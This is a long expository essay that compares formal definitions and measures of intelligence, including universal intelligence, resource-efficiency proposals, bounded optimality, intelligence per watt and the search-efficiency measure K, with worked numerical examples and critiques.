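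Bruce Edmonds argued on these grounds that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems don't apply because their definition doesn't weight all environments equally. They are right, and in the real world not every continuation seems equally likely. But their reply makes the weights even more important. A general agent has an advantage only because some environments count for more than others, and the reference machine determines which ones do.

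Legg and Hutter also allow that someone might find a more general theorem limiting the scores of computable agents, though they knew of no such result. The theorem would not apply to AIXI, which is incomputable.

### Why efficiency is missing

Under the formula, two agents that earn the same rewards get the same score, even if one uses far more computation than the other. Legg and Hutter left efficiency out deliberately. They argued that if limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already works within them, so the definition needn't mention them. If the limits are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they argued that it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

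They also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. They would even accept an agent that works from an impossibly large table of stored answers as intelligent, if it succeeded across a huge range of environments.

The first part of the argument is weak. Even if every agent has limited resources, some use far fewer than others to get the same result, and a definition can take account of that. The rat example is more convincing, but it conflicts with MIRI's intuition that the more economical of two equally able agents is the more intelligent. The kind of resource may explain why the intuitions differ, since solving a problem in fewer attempts seems clever in a way that having a smaller brain doesn't.

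Legg and Hutter call intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of AI research, but they treat it as separate from intelligence itself. Other researchers have added penalties for computation to the measure. Even without such penalties, an agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it learns, so agents that need less experience, which Legg and Hutter call "data efficient", tend to score higher.

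### Turning the definition into a test

A practical test can use only a finite sample of environments, and it needs a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague developed in 1998, uses a measure that is computable because it takes running time into account as well as program length. The test asks a person or program to complete letter sequences. One easy item, with a complexity of 9, is a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. A harder one, with a complexity of 14, is c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, and the answer is d. People who took the test got plausible results. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) adapts the format into a version referenced to large language models.

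Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-test is that its sequences don't respond to anything the agent does. A test of this kind can't show whether an agent explores well. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed a test for any subject, whether a child, an animal or a machine, at any level of ability or speed. They called it an "anytime" test because, as New Atlas reported, the tester can stop at any point and resume later, and a longer session gives a more accurate score.

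*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) avoids calculating complexity by generating programs at random, bit by bit, and using each one as an environment. Every extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so short programs turn up more often, and this gives them more weight without a separate calculation. For the C-test, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program had required running more than 2 trillion programs.

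Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for producing random values. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computation steps in a cycle. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and they ran each program twice, with the rewards reversed the second time, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs, with up to 100,000 cycles in each. In the longest runs, the agents ranked as expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by an agent that tracked only the average reward of each action. Three versions of Q-learning scored higher. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every step. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, scored highest. In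 shorter runs, the other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn.

When MC-AIXI's abilities were varied separately, more planning before each action consistently raised its score. Basing its predictions on a longer stretch of history seemed to help only up to a point, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

The ranking survived small changes to the machine, such as larger sets of symbols or a different order for the outputs. This is some evidence that an ordinary reference machine gives sensible results, and BF was the first one Legg and Veness tried. But they tried no others, and variants of a single machine are a weak check when the problem is the choice between very different machines. The sample also includes many trivial tasks. Almost 40% of the environments came from programs of 10 symbols or fewer,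 and Legg and Veness found that programs of fewer than five symbols produced nothing very interesting.

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave the same test to people and to Q-learning, with a special interface for the people. According to Legg and Veness, each environment had three, six or nine states, and random rules determined which state each action led to. The rewarding and punishing states changed during the test, following a fixed random path. The experimenters estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program.

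People did no better than Q-learning. In his earlier master's thesis, *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, Insa Cabrera (2011), one of the experimenters, aimed to check that differences in score matched the expected real differences in intelligence. Nobody expects Q-learning, which uses a simple table of estimates, to match a person, so the test failed by this standard. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that the results raised many questions about using a universal distribution of environments.

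Legg and Veness attributed the result to the environments. The patterns were simple and random, which suits an algorithm that records what happened after each move. The environments were also not a sample of all computable programs, so the result is stronger evidence against this test than against universal intelligence. But universal intelligence may share the problem, because it too gives most of its weight to simple, abstract environments, where a person's knowledge of objects, language and other people is no help. Legg and Hutter had raised the possibility in 2007 that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

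## Counting the cost: what efficiency is measured against

Universal intelligence measures success without counting the resources used to achieve it. Yudkowsky's "efficient cross-domain optimization" divides a system's optimisation power by the resources it used.

Yudkowsky takes resources into account mainly because of natural selection. It produced the butterfly, which human engineers couldn't build, so on results alone it would count as very intelligent. But it needed billions of years and a global ecosystem of millions of species, and Yudkowsky calls it stupid by human standards in *Optimization*. He later added that engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would far outdo biology.

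Yudkowsky was also answering an AI researcher who had suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought this mistook the resources a system uses for what it achieves. He quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who had made the same complaint about counting lines of code as output.

### The dispute with Robin Hanson

Hanson replied that dividing by resources "makes little sense". He proposed a *production function*, which economists use to relate an output to all the inputs that affect it, such as a harvest to land, labour and fertiliser. It shows how much an extra unit of one input would add while the others stay the same. An average can hide this. If ten workers harvest 100 tonnes and an eleventh raises the total to 101, the average is still above nine tonnes per worker, although the eleventh added only one tonne.

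In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky pointed out that Hanson's method also divides output by resources, but in small increments. He accepted that his own version was naive. Suppose one mind gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought they may not be equally well designed, and guessed that the 80-bit mind is the better one.

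The arithmetic supports his guess. Each extra bit makes an outcome twice as rare, so an 80-bit outcome is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one. A blind search that tested one random option per operation would reach about 40 bits in a trillion operations, and a second trillion would add only about one bit. So the 40-bit mind may be doing no better than blind search.

Division also requires interchangeable units, and memories, unlike computing cycles, are not interchangeable. If someone writes an essay by drawing on a thousand different memories, it is hard to say how much of a resource she has used. Economists compare unlike things by their market prices. Yudkowsky objected that this leaves the valuing to somebody else, and that prices will be wrong in a society whose hedge funds are stupid. Prices also cannot help measure the intelligence of a whole economy, because a more capable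 economy might set different ones.

Looking inside the system doesn't settle what its resources are worth either. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a well-run AI would balance its resources, so that moving a little computing power from one task to another would never improve its expected results. But suppose an AI treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing. Memory may be worth that much, or the AI may be using its processor badly. An observer can't tell which without already knowing how intelligent the AI is.

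### More from the same resources

Yudkowsky retreated to a *partial ordering*, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. One system ranks above another if it achieves at least as much, uses no more of any resource, and does better on at least one of these counts. *Living Together* (2017) similarly allows an agent to count as more intelligent if it reaches the same goal with fewer resources, provided both agents have the same information. That last condition excludes the woman who opens the lock with the code on a slip of paper.

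Suppose four systems work on the same problems, with these invented results:

| System | Result | Operations | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 bits | 1 trillion | 10 GB |
| B | 80 bits | 2 trillion | 10 GB |
| C | 40 bits | 2 trillion | 10 GB |
| D | 40 bits | 0.5 trillion | 40 GB |

A ranks above C because it gets the same result with half the operations. B also ranks above C because it gets twice the bits from the same resources. The other four pairs can't be ranked, because B achieves more than A but uses more operations, and D saves operations by using more memory.

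Further tests can settle some of these comparisons. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* noticed that nobody had said how each of Yudkowsky's two minds would do with the other's resources. If A reaches only 41 bits with two trillion operations, B is better at that budget but might still be worse at one trillion. Such reversals happen in practice, as when MC-AIXI's rank changed with the length of the run.

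A partial ordering doesn't need an exchange rate between operations and memory, but it doesn't rank most of the pairs that people want to compare, such as a person and a computer.

### Which cost to count

Yampolskiy (2011) describes efficiency as how well a system uses resources such as time, space and energy. Which of two systems is more efficient can depend on which resource is measured. Suppose two robots face the four-dial lock, and each takes five seconds to enter a code (the figures are again invented). The searcher tries the codes in order. The guesser first spends ten minutes running a language model on the owner's records, then tries the most likely codes first.

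| Cost | Searcher | Guesser | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (codes entered) | 5,000 | 40 | Guesser |
| Time | 6.9 hours | 13 minutes | Guesser |
| Computation | 1 million operations | 1,000 trillion operations | Searcher |
| Energy | 250 kJ | 308 kJ | Searcher |
| Data | None | 200 pages | Searcher |
| Money | $6.94 | $2.22 | Guesser |

Money can combine the other costs, but the total depends on current prices. In this example, the robots cost $1 an hour and the model costs $2 a session. If the model's price rises to $7, the searcher becomes the cheaper robot, although neither robot has changed.

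Energy has the advantage that prices don't affect it. But energy in an atomic nucleus is useless to an agent that can't extract it, so even the energy available to an agent depends partly on its abilities.

The circumstances often determine what to measure efficiency against. Time matters if a guard will return in an hour, and the number of tries matters if the lock jams after 50 wrong codes. Without such facts, neither robot is simply more efficient than the other.

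### Charging for design, training and evolution

The robots use all these resources while opening the lock. But people also had to train the guesser's language model and design both robots. *Optimization* suggests measuring how much of this earlier intellectual work was needed to get the same result with the same resources or fewer, as an alternative to dividing by resources.

A good reason to count earlier work when measuring efficiency is that someone could otherwise spend years computing the answers to a set of problems and load them into a machine, which would then look extremely efficient.

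However, work done once can serve many problems, so the average work per problem depends on how many problems there are. Suppose training a system takes a million units of work, after which each problem takes 1 unit, while an untrained system needs 101 units per problem. The trained system needs less total work, including training, only if there are more than 10,000 problems.

If the resources counted for a human engineer included everything natural selection used to produce humans, engineers could hardly come out as more efficient than natural selection. Yudkowsky's main reason for counting resources would then disappear.

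Ignoring the resources used in earlier development is also unfair in some comparisons. Two people share nearly all of their evolutionary history, so leaving it out barely affects a comparison between them. But when a person is compared with a program, the person has inborn abilities that took billions of years to evolve, and the program has whatever its designers built in. Which resources to count depends on the decision. Someone choosing between existing systems can ignore what others used to develop them, but someone deciding whether to build a new system has to count what its development would take.

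### Goertzel's formula

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), put a division by resources into a formula based on Legg and Hutter's. He called the result *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, and gave it again in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). With the notation slightly simplified, it is:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × η(Q) × V(π, μ, g, T) / Q

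The sum runs over environments μ, goals g, time periods T and amounts of resource Q. ν(μ) is the weight of an environment, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal in that environment. τ is 1 if T is a sensible length of time for judging the goal, and 0 otherwise. V is the agent's expected reward, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of resource while earning that reward.

Unlike universal intelligence, the formula doesn't have to give simpler environments more weight. A tester can choose weights that favour the kinds of problem a person or a practical AI system is likely to face. Goertzel wanted this because people and practical AI systems are both partly specialised.

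With one environment, one goal and one period, the score is the expected reward multiplied by the average of 1/Q. An agent that earns 0.8 and always uses 4 units scores 0.2. Another agent that also earns 0.8, but uses 1 unit half the time and 7 units the other half, scores 0.46. Both use 4 units on average, but averaging 1/Q gives more weight to the runs that use fewer units. It is hard to see why an agent should count as more than twice as intelligent because the number of units it uses varies.

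Goertzel merges time, memory and energy into the single number Q for simplicity, so the formula still needs exchange rates between them. He also suggests treating the three as separate objectives to balance against success. One would then look for agents that can't improve on one objective without doing worse on another, which again gives a partial ordering.

### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, treat limited resources as a constraint instead of dividing by them. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program does at least as well as any other program its machine could run:

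l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

M is the machine, E is a set of environments, each with a probability, and V is the expected utility of running the program l on M. "Argmax" means the program with the highest V.

They contrast this with perfect rationality, which requires an agent to take the best action at every moment. No real chess program can do this, because working out the best move takes time. A program that searched every line to the end would find the right move, but might take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock. A bounded-optimal program must exist, at least for a machine with a fixed amount of memory, because such a machine can hold only a finite number of programs and at least one of them must do best.

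Time matters here through its effect on utility. In one of their examples, an agent has three procedures for making a decision. One takes 2 seconds and gives a decision worth 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. All three yield 0.1 per second, so dividing value by time can't choose between them. The circumstances can:

- With a deadline at 6 seconds, the 5-second procedure is best.
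- With a deadline at 8 seconds, the 7-second procedure is best.
- If each second of delay costs 0.05, the three are worth 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35, so the 7-second procedure is best.
- If the deadline could fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure finishes in time on only 30% of occasions and is worth 0.21. The 5-second procedure is worth 0.25.

Russell and Subramanian proved that when the deadline is known, or when each second of delay reduces the answer's value by a fixed amount, the agent never needs more than one procedure. When the deadline is uncertain, it can help to run a quick procedure before a slower one, so that an answer is ready if time runs out. They applied this to a mail-sorting machine that has to route each letter before the next one arrives.

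Bounded optimality is useful for judging whether a designer has made good use of a particular machine, but it doesn't provide a scale of intelligence. A thermostat may be running the best program its simple circuits allow, which would make it bounded-optimal but not intelligent.

### When to stop thinking

Thinking longer often improves a decision, but it takes time and effort. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the cost of deliberation.

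Suppose a traveller has to choose between two roads. One leads to a job worth $100 and the other leads nowhere. A guess has a 50% chance of being right. Each phone call for advice halves the chance of error and costs $5.

| Calls | Chance of the right road | Expected earnings | Earnings minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 1 | 75% | $75.00 | $70.00 |
| 2 | 87.5% | $87.50 | $77.50 |
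| 3 | 93.75% | $93.75 | $78.75 |
| 4 | 96.88% | $96.88 | $76.88 |

She should stop after three calls, because a fourth would add about $3 to her earnings and cost $5. If she chose by dividing earnings by cost, she would make fewer calls, since one call earns $15 per dollar spent and three earn only $6.25. She would in fact make none, because guessing costs nothing and so has an infinite ratio. Looking at the effect of one more unit, as Hanson prefers, works better here.

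Working out the table takes time too, and deciding whether to work it out takes a little more. Russell and Subramanian make this objection to Good, noting that finding the best way to think about a single decision can be harder than making the decision. Their solution is to choose a program in advance for all the decisions it is likely to face. For example, the traveller might have a rule of making three calls about any job of this size.

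In 2020, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a similar approach to human psychology, called *resource-rational analysis*. It explains how people think as the best use of the limited resources of a human brain. In simplified form, the best strategy is:

h* = argmax (E[u(h)] − E[cost(h)]), over all strategies h that the brain can carry out

Here E[u(h)] is the expected utility of the result, and E[cost(h)] is the expected cost of the time and mental effort. A researcher specifies the problem, the available strategies and their costs, works out which strategy is best, and compares it with what people do. A habit that looks irrational may be sensible once these costs are counted. For example, someone who makes a rough estimate and stops adjusting it before it is accurate may be saving more effort than the extra accuracy is worth.

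A researcher who can freely adjust the costs can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Hanson's objection about preferences also applies to costs, so the explanation is convincing only if other evidence supports the assumed costs.

### Wealth, scale and easy tasks

Hanson objected in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* that wealth and power also allow people to achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with raw optimisation power, and the next day he proposed dividing that power by the resources used. By this measure, a millionaire who gets a rare result by spending a fortune would score poorly.

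The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a more recent version of the objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and someone asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concluded that he had really defined power, and that his definition made Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, though having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

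Dividing by resources works better for money than for authority. Money is gone once someone spends it, but a ruler can give an order and still have the authority to give another. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* suggested that something is a resource only if using it for one goal makes it unavailable for another. By that test, much of a ruler's authority doesn't count as a resource. It is better to hold authority constant and ask who would achieve more in the same office. This fits the partial ordering, although the comparison can't be tested for a historical ruler such as Stalin.

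A commenter on Patel's essay replied that thousands of copies of an AI could gain power by combining a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill. This may be true, but it means that intelligence could lead to power, not that the two are the same.

Another objection is that measuring efficiency can make the less capable system look more intelligent. One critic of Yudkowsky's definition imagined a supercomputer that thinks like a third grader and a phone that thinks like a second grader on a thousandth of the resources. Most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent, but dividing by resources puts the phone far ahead. Legg and Hutter treat efficiency as separate from intelligence, so their definition agrees with most people here. However, *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that under their definition, wasted computation never lowers an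 agent's score.

A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* suggested counting scalability, the ability to make use of extra resources, as part of intelligence. Suppose one system reaches 40 bits with a trillion operations and 41 with two trillion, while another reaches 30 and 80 with the same budgets. A single ratio, taken at either budget, doesn't show how much each system gains from the extra operations. The production function Hanson proposed would show this, so it seems the better way to describe a system, even though it doesn't reduce intelligence to one number.

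An agent can also get a high efficiency score from easy tasks. In Goertzel's formula, an agent that earns a reward of 0.01 with 0.001 units of resource scores 10, while the agent that earned 0.8 with 4 units scored 0.2. Adding harder problems doesn't necessarily help, because one very large ratio can dominate the sum. One remedy is to compare resource use only among systems that reach the same level of success. Another is to subtract resource use from the reward instead of dividing by it, so that an agent can't score more than the reward it earns.

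### Intelligence per watt

Some recent measures of intelligence base efficiency on the energy or power a system uses. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* measures intelligence as adaptation with limited resources and derives limits on how much intelligence a system can get from a given amount of power. It derives these limits using the physicist Rolf Landauer's work on the energy needed for computing, which showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat.

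Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured the efficiency of language models small enough to run on a personal computer. They defined intelligence per watt as average accuracy divided by average power, and also calculated accuracy per joule. A watt is one joule per second, so accuracy per watt doesn't count how long an answer takes. If one model draws 100 watts for 10 seconds and an equally accurate model draws 200 watts for 2 seconds, the first is twice as efficient per watt, but the second is 2.5 times as efficient per joule.

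They tested more than 20 models on eight kinds of chip with about a million queries, half of them from real ChatGPT conversations. For the conversations, an answer counted as accurate if another model judged it at least as good as one from a much larger model. The best single model succeeded on 71.4% of queries on average. If each query went to the small model best suited to it, small models together could handle 88.7%.

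Between 2023 and 2025, accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold. Better models accounted for a factor of 3.1, and better chips for a factor of 1.7. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold, because newer chips also produced answers faster. The two measures ranked the systems in much the same order, though it is easy to construct examples in which the rankings reverse.

"Intelligence per watt" measures a model and a chip together, so the name is misleading if taken literally. Identical models scored at least 1.4 times higher on data-centre chips than on local ones, but moving a model to a data centre doesn't make it more intelligent. The measure also covers only the power the chip draws while answering, which leaves out training.

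Accuracy per watt has the same weakness as Goertzel's formula, in that it can reward easy successes too highly. One of the test sets consists of questions with ten possible answers, so a program that picked answers at random would be right 10% of the time. Because it would use almost no power, it could score higher than every language model.

When Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate practical savings, they avoid this problem by holding the quality of answers constant. They simulated a system that sends each query to a small local model if one can handle it, and otherwise to a large model in a data centre. Compared with using the large models for every query, this cut energy, computation and cost by 60–80%. A system that chose correctly only 80% of the time still achieved about 80% of the possible savings.

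## Search efficiency: comparing a solver with blind search

Opening a lock in 40 tries is a good result if the lock has 10,000 possible codes and a poor one if it has 50. The number of tries doesn't account for the difficulty of the problem, and neither does the energy or money used. One remedy is to estimate how many tries, or how much energy or money, an agent acting at random would need to solve the same problem, and compare the two figures.

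### Problem-solving as search

The comparison builds on Newell and Simon's account of problem-solving, in which a solver generates candidate solutions until one passes a test. Most candidates take several steps to build, with a choice at each step, so the possibilities form a tree. The number of choices at each step is the *branching factor*. A tree with branching factor B and a depth of D steps has B^D end points.

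Suppose a driver is looking for a house six junctions away, and every junction offers ten roads. There are a million possible routes, or a trillion if the house is twelve junctions away. Newell and Simon thought the task of intelligence was to prevent this exponential growth in search.

A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb about which choices to try first or ignore. If the driver knows the house is to the north, he or she can consider only the three roads at each junction that head roughly that way. That leaves 729 routes of six junctions and 531,441 of twelve. The heuristic shrinks the search about 1,400-fold for six junctions and 1.9 million-fold for twelve. But the number of routes still grows exponentially, and if the only road to the house first heads south, the driver will never find the house.

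Some heuristics remove the need for search. To solve AX + B = CX + D, someone could try numbers for X at random. A student who knows algebra notices the unwanted CX on the right and subtracts it from both sides, then subtracts B and divides by A − C. Each step reduces a difference between the equation and the form of the answer, so the student never has to backtrack. Chess masters can't avoid search completely, but Newell and Simon reported that the best players seldom consider more than 100 branches, while some programs of the time examined a million or more.

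A solver can also describe the problem differently. If someone cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Newell and Simon suggested that a solver who sees this may still have searched, but among descriptions of the problem instead of arrangements of dominoes. This complicates any measure based on the size of the problem space, because the size depends on the description.

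### A formula for search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, extended this account to living things without brains. They describe a problem space by five components:

- the states (S), including the starting states and the goal states
- the operators (O), which are the possible moves, each with a cost
- the constraints (C), which forbid certain moves in certain states
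- the evaluation (E), a number for how good each state is by the agent's own goal
- the horizon (H), the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

Newell and Simon treated the constraints and the evaluation mainly as part of the solver's strategy. Chis-Ciure and Levin include them in the problem space because they think organisms often solve problems by changing the constraints or the evaluation.

Their measure, search efficiency, is:

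K = log10(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_blind is the expected amount of resources that a random walk, which chooses among the permitted moves without preference, uses to reach a goal state. τ_agent is the expected amount that the agent uses. Both can be measured in tries, seconds or joules, as long as the unit is the same. An agent that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each extra unit of K means that the agent reaches the goal with a tenth of the resources.

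The formula suits problems that the agent always solves eventually. If an agent usually opens a lock in two tries but occasionally never succeeds, its expected number of tries is infinite and its K is minus infinity.

### The lock with clicks

Someone who enters random codes into the four-dial lock without keeping track of them needs 10,000 tries on average. This is blind search, so K is 0.

Now suppose that each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, as in Simon's example of the faulty safe. An agent that tests one dial at a time needs 5.5 tries per dial on average, or 22 for the whole lock. K is log10(10,000/22), or about 2.66.

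An agent that always opens this lock on the first try has a K of 4, the highest possible. One unit of K is about 3.32 bits, so a K of 4 is 13.3 bits, which is also the optimisation power of opening the lock. Unlike optimisation power, K falls as the number of tries rises.

Because K is a logarithm, the K values for successive reductions in the number of tries can be added. The agent's 455-fold reduction on the lock comes from listening for clicks and avoiding repeats. Listening lets it set each dial separately. If it did this but picked numbers at random, sometimes repeating one, it would need on average 10 tries per dial, or 40 in all, which is a 250-fold reduction and a K of 2.40. Avoiding repeats cuts the 40 tries to 22 and adds 0.26 to K. Chis-Ciure and Levin hope to use such sums to find out how much each mechanism in an organism contributes to its efficiency.

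Adding the K values of separate stages gives the right total only if the savings multiply, and they often don't when an agent completes one stage after another. On a single dial, a blind searcher needs 10 tries and the agent 5.5, so K is 0.26. Adding four of these gives 1.04, but K for the whole four-dial problem is 2.66. Although the dials are independent, the agent's tries add up across successive stages, so the ratios don't multiply. Chis-Ciure and Levin state this condition in their derivation, but elsewhere they describe K more loosely as additive across independent sub-runs.

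### Heuristics on a physical puzzle

In *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact*, Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow (2025) compared search heuristics on the Soma Cube, a puzzle with seven pieces that fit together into a 3 × 3 × 3 cube. The puzzle has 240 solutions, not counting rotations and reflections. They estimated an average branching factor of 29.28 from a sample of positions. The number of choices falls as the cube fills up.

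They scored each search program by its *effective branching factor*, b, which they calculated from the number of positions the program generated, N:

1 + b + b² + b³ + b⁴ + b⁵ + b⁶ = N

Modest changes in b greatly change the size of the search. For example, reducing b from 10 to 5 cuts the number of positions from 1,111,111 to 19,531, a factor of about 57.

The simplest program placed pieces at random wherever they fitted, and backtracked when it got stuck. Kardeş and colleagues then added heuristics based on how people handle real pieces:

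- fill the cells in a fixed order, or complete the bottom layer first
- abandon any position with an isolated hole of one or two cells, since every piece fills at least three
- fill the cell with the fewest possible placements first
- find "landmarks" in advance, meaning partly built cubes that lead to many solutions, and jump straight to them.

Landmarks reduced the effective branching factor the most, partly because the program also recorded which positions were dead ends. Abandoning positions with holes was the other large improvement. Finding more landmarks in advance shortened the search but lengthened the preparation. The balance between preparation and search was best for landmarks with two pieces in place, and extra preparation helped less with three. Leaving the preparation out of K would overstate the landmark program's efficiency.

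The simplest program was already better than a random walk because it backtracked systematically. The savings would therefore be larger if measured against a random walk, which is the baseline for K.

The study also shows that a physical object can reduce the search. Solid pieces can't overlap, so a person holding them never has to consider positions in which they do. The same puzzle written as a logical formula has more than 150,000 conditions, and Kardeş and colleagues consider it too hard in that form for people to solve by direct reasoning. However, they ran only programs and relied on earlier psychological research to link the heuristics to human habits. Their results show how much the heuristics can reduce search, but not how much people actually benefit from using them.

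### An amoeba and a flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin calculated K for two organisms. One is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a single-celled amoeba that follows a trail of the chemical cyclic AMP. In their model, it has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, to reach food.

They estimated the time for blind search as L²/D, where L is the distance and D describes how fast a cell drifts when it moves at random. Experiments that tracked single cells put D at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, so drifting 100 micrometres takes 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They took 100 seconds as the time for a cell that follows the chemical. Following the chemical is therefore 150 to 200 times faster than blind search, and K is between 2.18 and 2.30. Another common version of the formula, L²/2D, halves this advantage and gives K between 1.88 and 2.00.

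The figure of 100 seconds may be too low. Chis-Ciure and Levin also report that the amoeba extends a pseudopod, a temporary "foot" about 3 micrometres long, roughly every 15 seconds. If each one carries the cell forward by its full length, the journey takes about 500 seconds, and the cell is only 30 to 40 times faster than chance, with a K of about 1.5 or 1.6.

Their other organism is the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, which can regrow its head. In 2019, Emmons-Bell and colleagues reported that barium chloride destroys the heads of most worms within three days. By day 37, worms that stay in the solution have grown a new head that tolerates the chemical. About 2,700 genes differed in activity between the new heads and normal ones. The worms lose their tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, so the change isn't a permanent genetic one.

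The calculation of K has four steps:

1. Assume that tolerance requires the right combination of ten of the 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10^27 such combinations.
2. Assume that 100,000 stem cells search at once, and that each tries a new combination every 30 hours.
3. Trying every combination once then takes about 6 × 10^27 seconds, or 190 billion billion years.
4. Divide by the worm's 37 days, which are about 3.2 million seconds. The ratio is about 10^21, so K is about 21.

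Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a conservative estimate, because many more genes could have been involved. But the assumption of ten genes almost entirely determines the result. With the other assumptions unchanged, different numbers of genes give very different scores:

| Genes that must change together | Time for blind search | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
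| 10 | 1.9 × 10^20 years | 21.3 |
| 20 | 5.6 × 10^42 years | 43.7 |

If two genes are enough, the worm is barely better than chance.

The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million do, blind search finds one about a million times sooner, and K falls by 6. And if each correct change makes a cell slightly more tolerant, the cells can find the changes one at a time instead of all at once. The experiment showed that the worms adapt to an unfamiliar poison in 37 days, which is impressive, but it didn't show whether they searched for a solution or, if they did, how large the search space was.

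### The choice of baseline

Almost any mechanism that moves steadily towards a result will beat chance. Ortin reports in *The Philosophy Of Plant Cognition* that the philosopher Fred Adams has likened plants to garage doors. Suppose a motor opens a garage door in 100 small steps, all upward. A door that moved up or down at random would need about 10,000 steps, because the time a random walk takes grows with the square of the distance. The motorised door therefore has a K of 2, about the same as the amoeba. Dividing the same movement into 1,000 smaller steps raises its K to 3.

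Chis-Ciure and Levin anticipate the objection that organisms obviously beat chance. They reply that K turns this truism into a number that researchers can compare and test. The reply would be good if K were stable, but the door and flatworm examples show how much K can depend on how the problem is described.

They accept that K is only as good as its baseline and require the random walk to have the same permitted moves and costs as the agent. This rule prevents some unfair comparisons but still allows more than one baseline. On the clicking lock, a blind searcher might enter whole codes at random, which takes 10,000 tries and gives the agent its K of 2.66. Or it might turn one dial at random until it clicks, then move to the next, which takes 40 tries and gives the agent a K of only 0.26. Which baseline is right depends on whether leaving a dial alone after it clicks is a rule of the lock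 or a clever decision by the agent.

K also rises with the size of the problem. With the same technique of listening for clicks, K is about 17.3 on Simon's ten-dial safe, compared with 2.66 on the four-dial lock. So the flatworm's 21 and the amoeba's 2 are very weak evidence of which organism is more intelligent, even if both figures are right.

Comparing two solvers on the same problem is safer, because the number of tries blind search needs cancels out. An agent that needs 22 tries scores 2.36 higher than one that needs 5,000, whatever the baseline. But the difference in K is then just the logarithm of the ratio between their numbers of tries, so the comparison with chance adds nothing.

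### Whether cells are cognitive

Chis-Ciure and Levin wanted K to help with a dispute about whether cells and tissues have cognition. Their field, *diverse intelligence*, studies problem-solving in cells, tissues and other systems that psychologists have usually ignored. *Cognition spaces* (2026) raises the concern that a permissive definition could extend cognition to anything that organises itself or responds to its surroundings. Researchers in diverse intelligence reply that experiments should determine where the tools of behavioural science are useful.

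Adams objects that words such as "learning" and "memory" change their meaning when biologists apply them to cells. He thinks real cognition requires representations, which are internal states that stand for something. These states must be capable of being wrong, and they must present a thing in a particular way. For example, a man can want to meet a famous novelist without wanting to meet his neighbour, even if she is the novelist.

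Chis-Ciure and Levin answer with another flatworm experiment. A pattern of electrical voltages across the worm's body guides how many heads it regrows. Researchers can use a drug to alter this pattern in a normal-looking worm with one head. If they then cut the worm, it grows two heads, and it does so again after later cuts. The pattern therefore stores what the worm will build after an injury, not its present shape. Chis-Ciure and Levin add that tissues can misread such patterns and grow abnormally, which they regard as a basic form of error.

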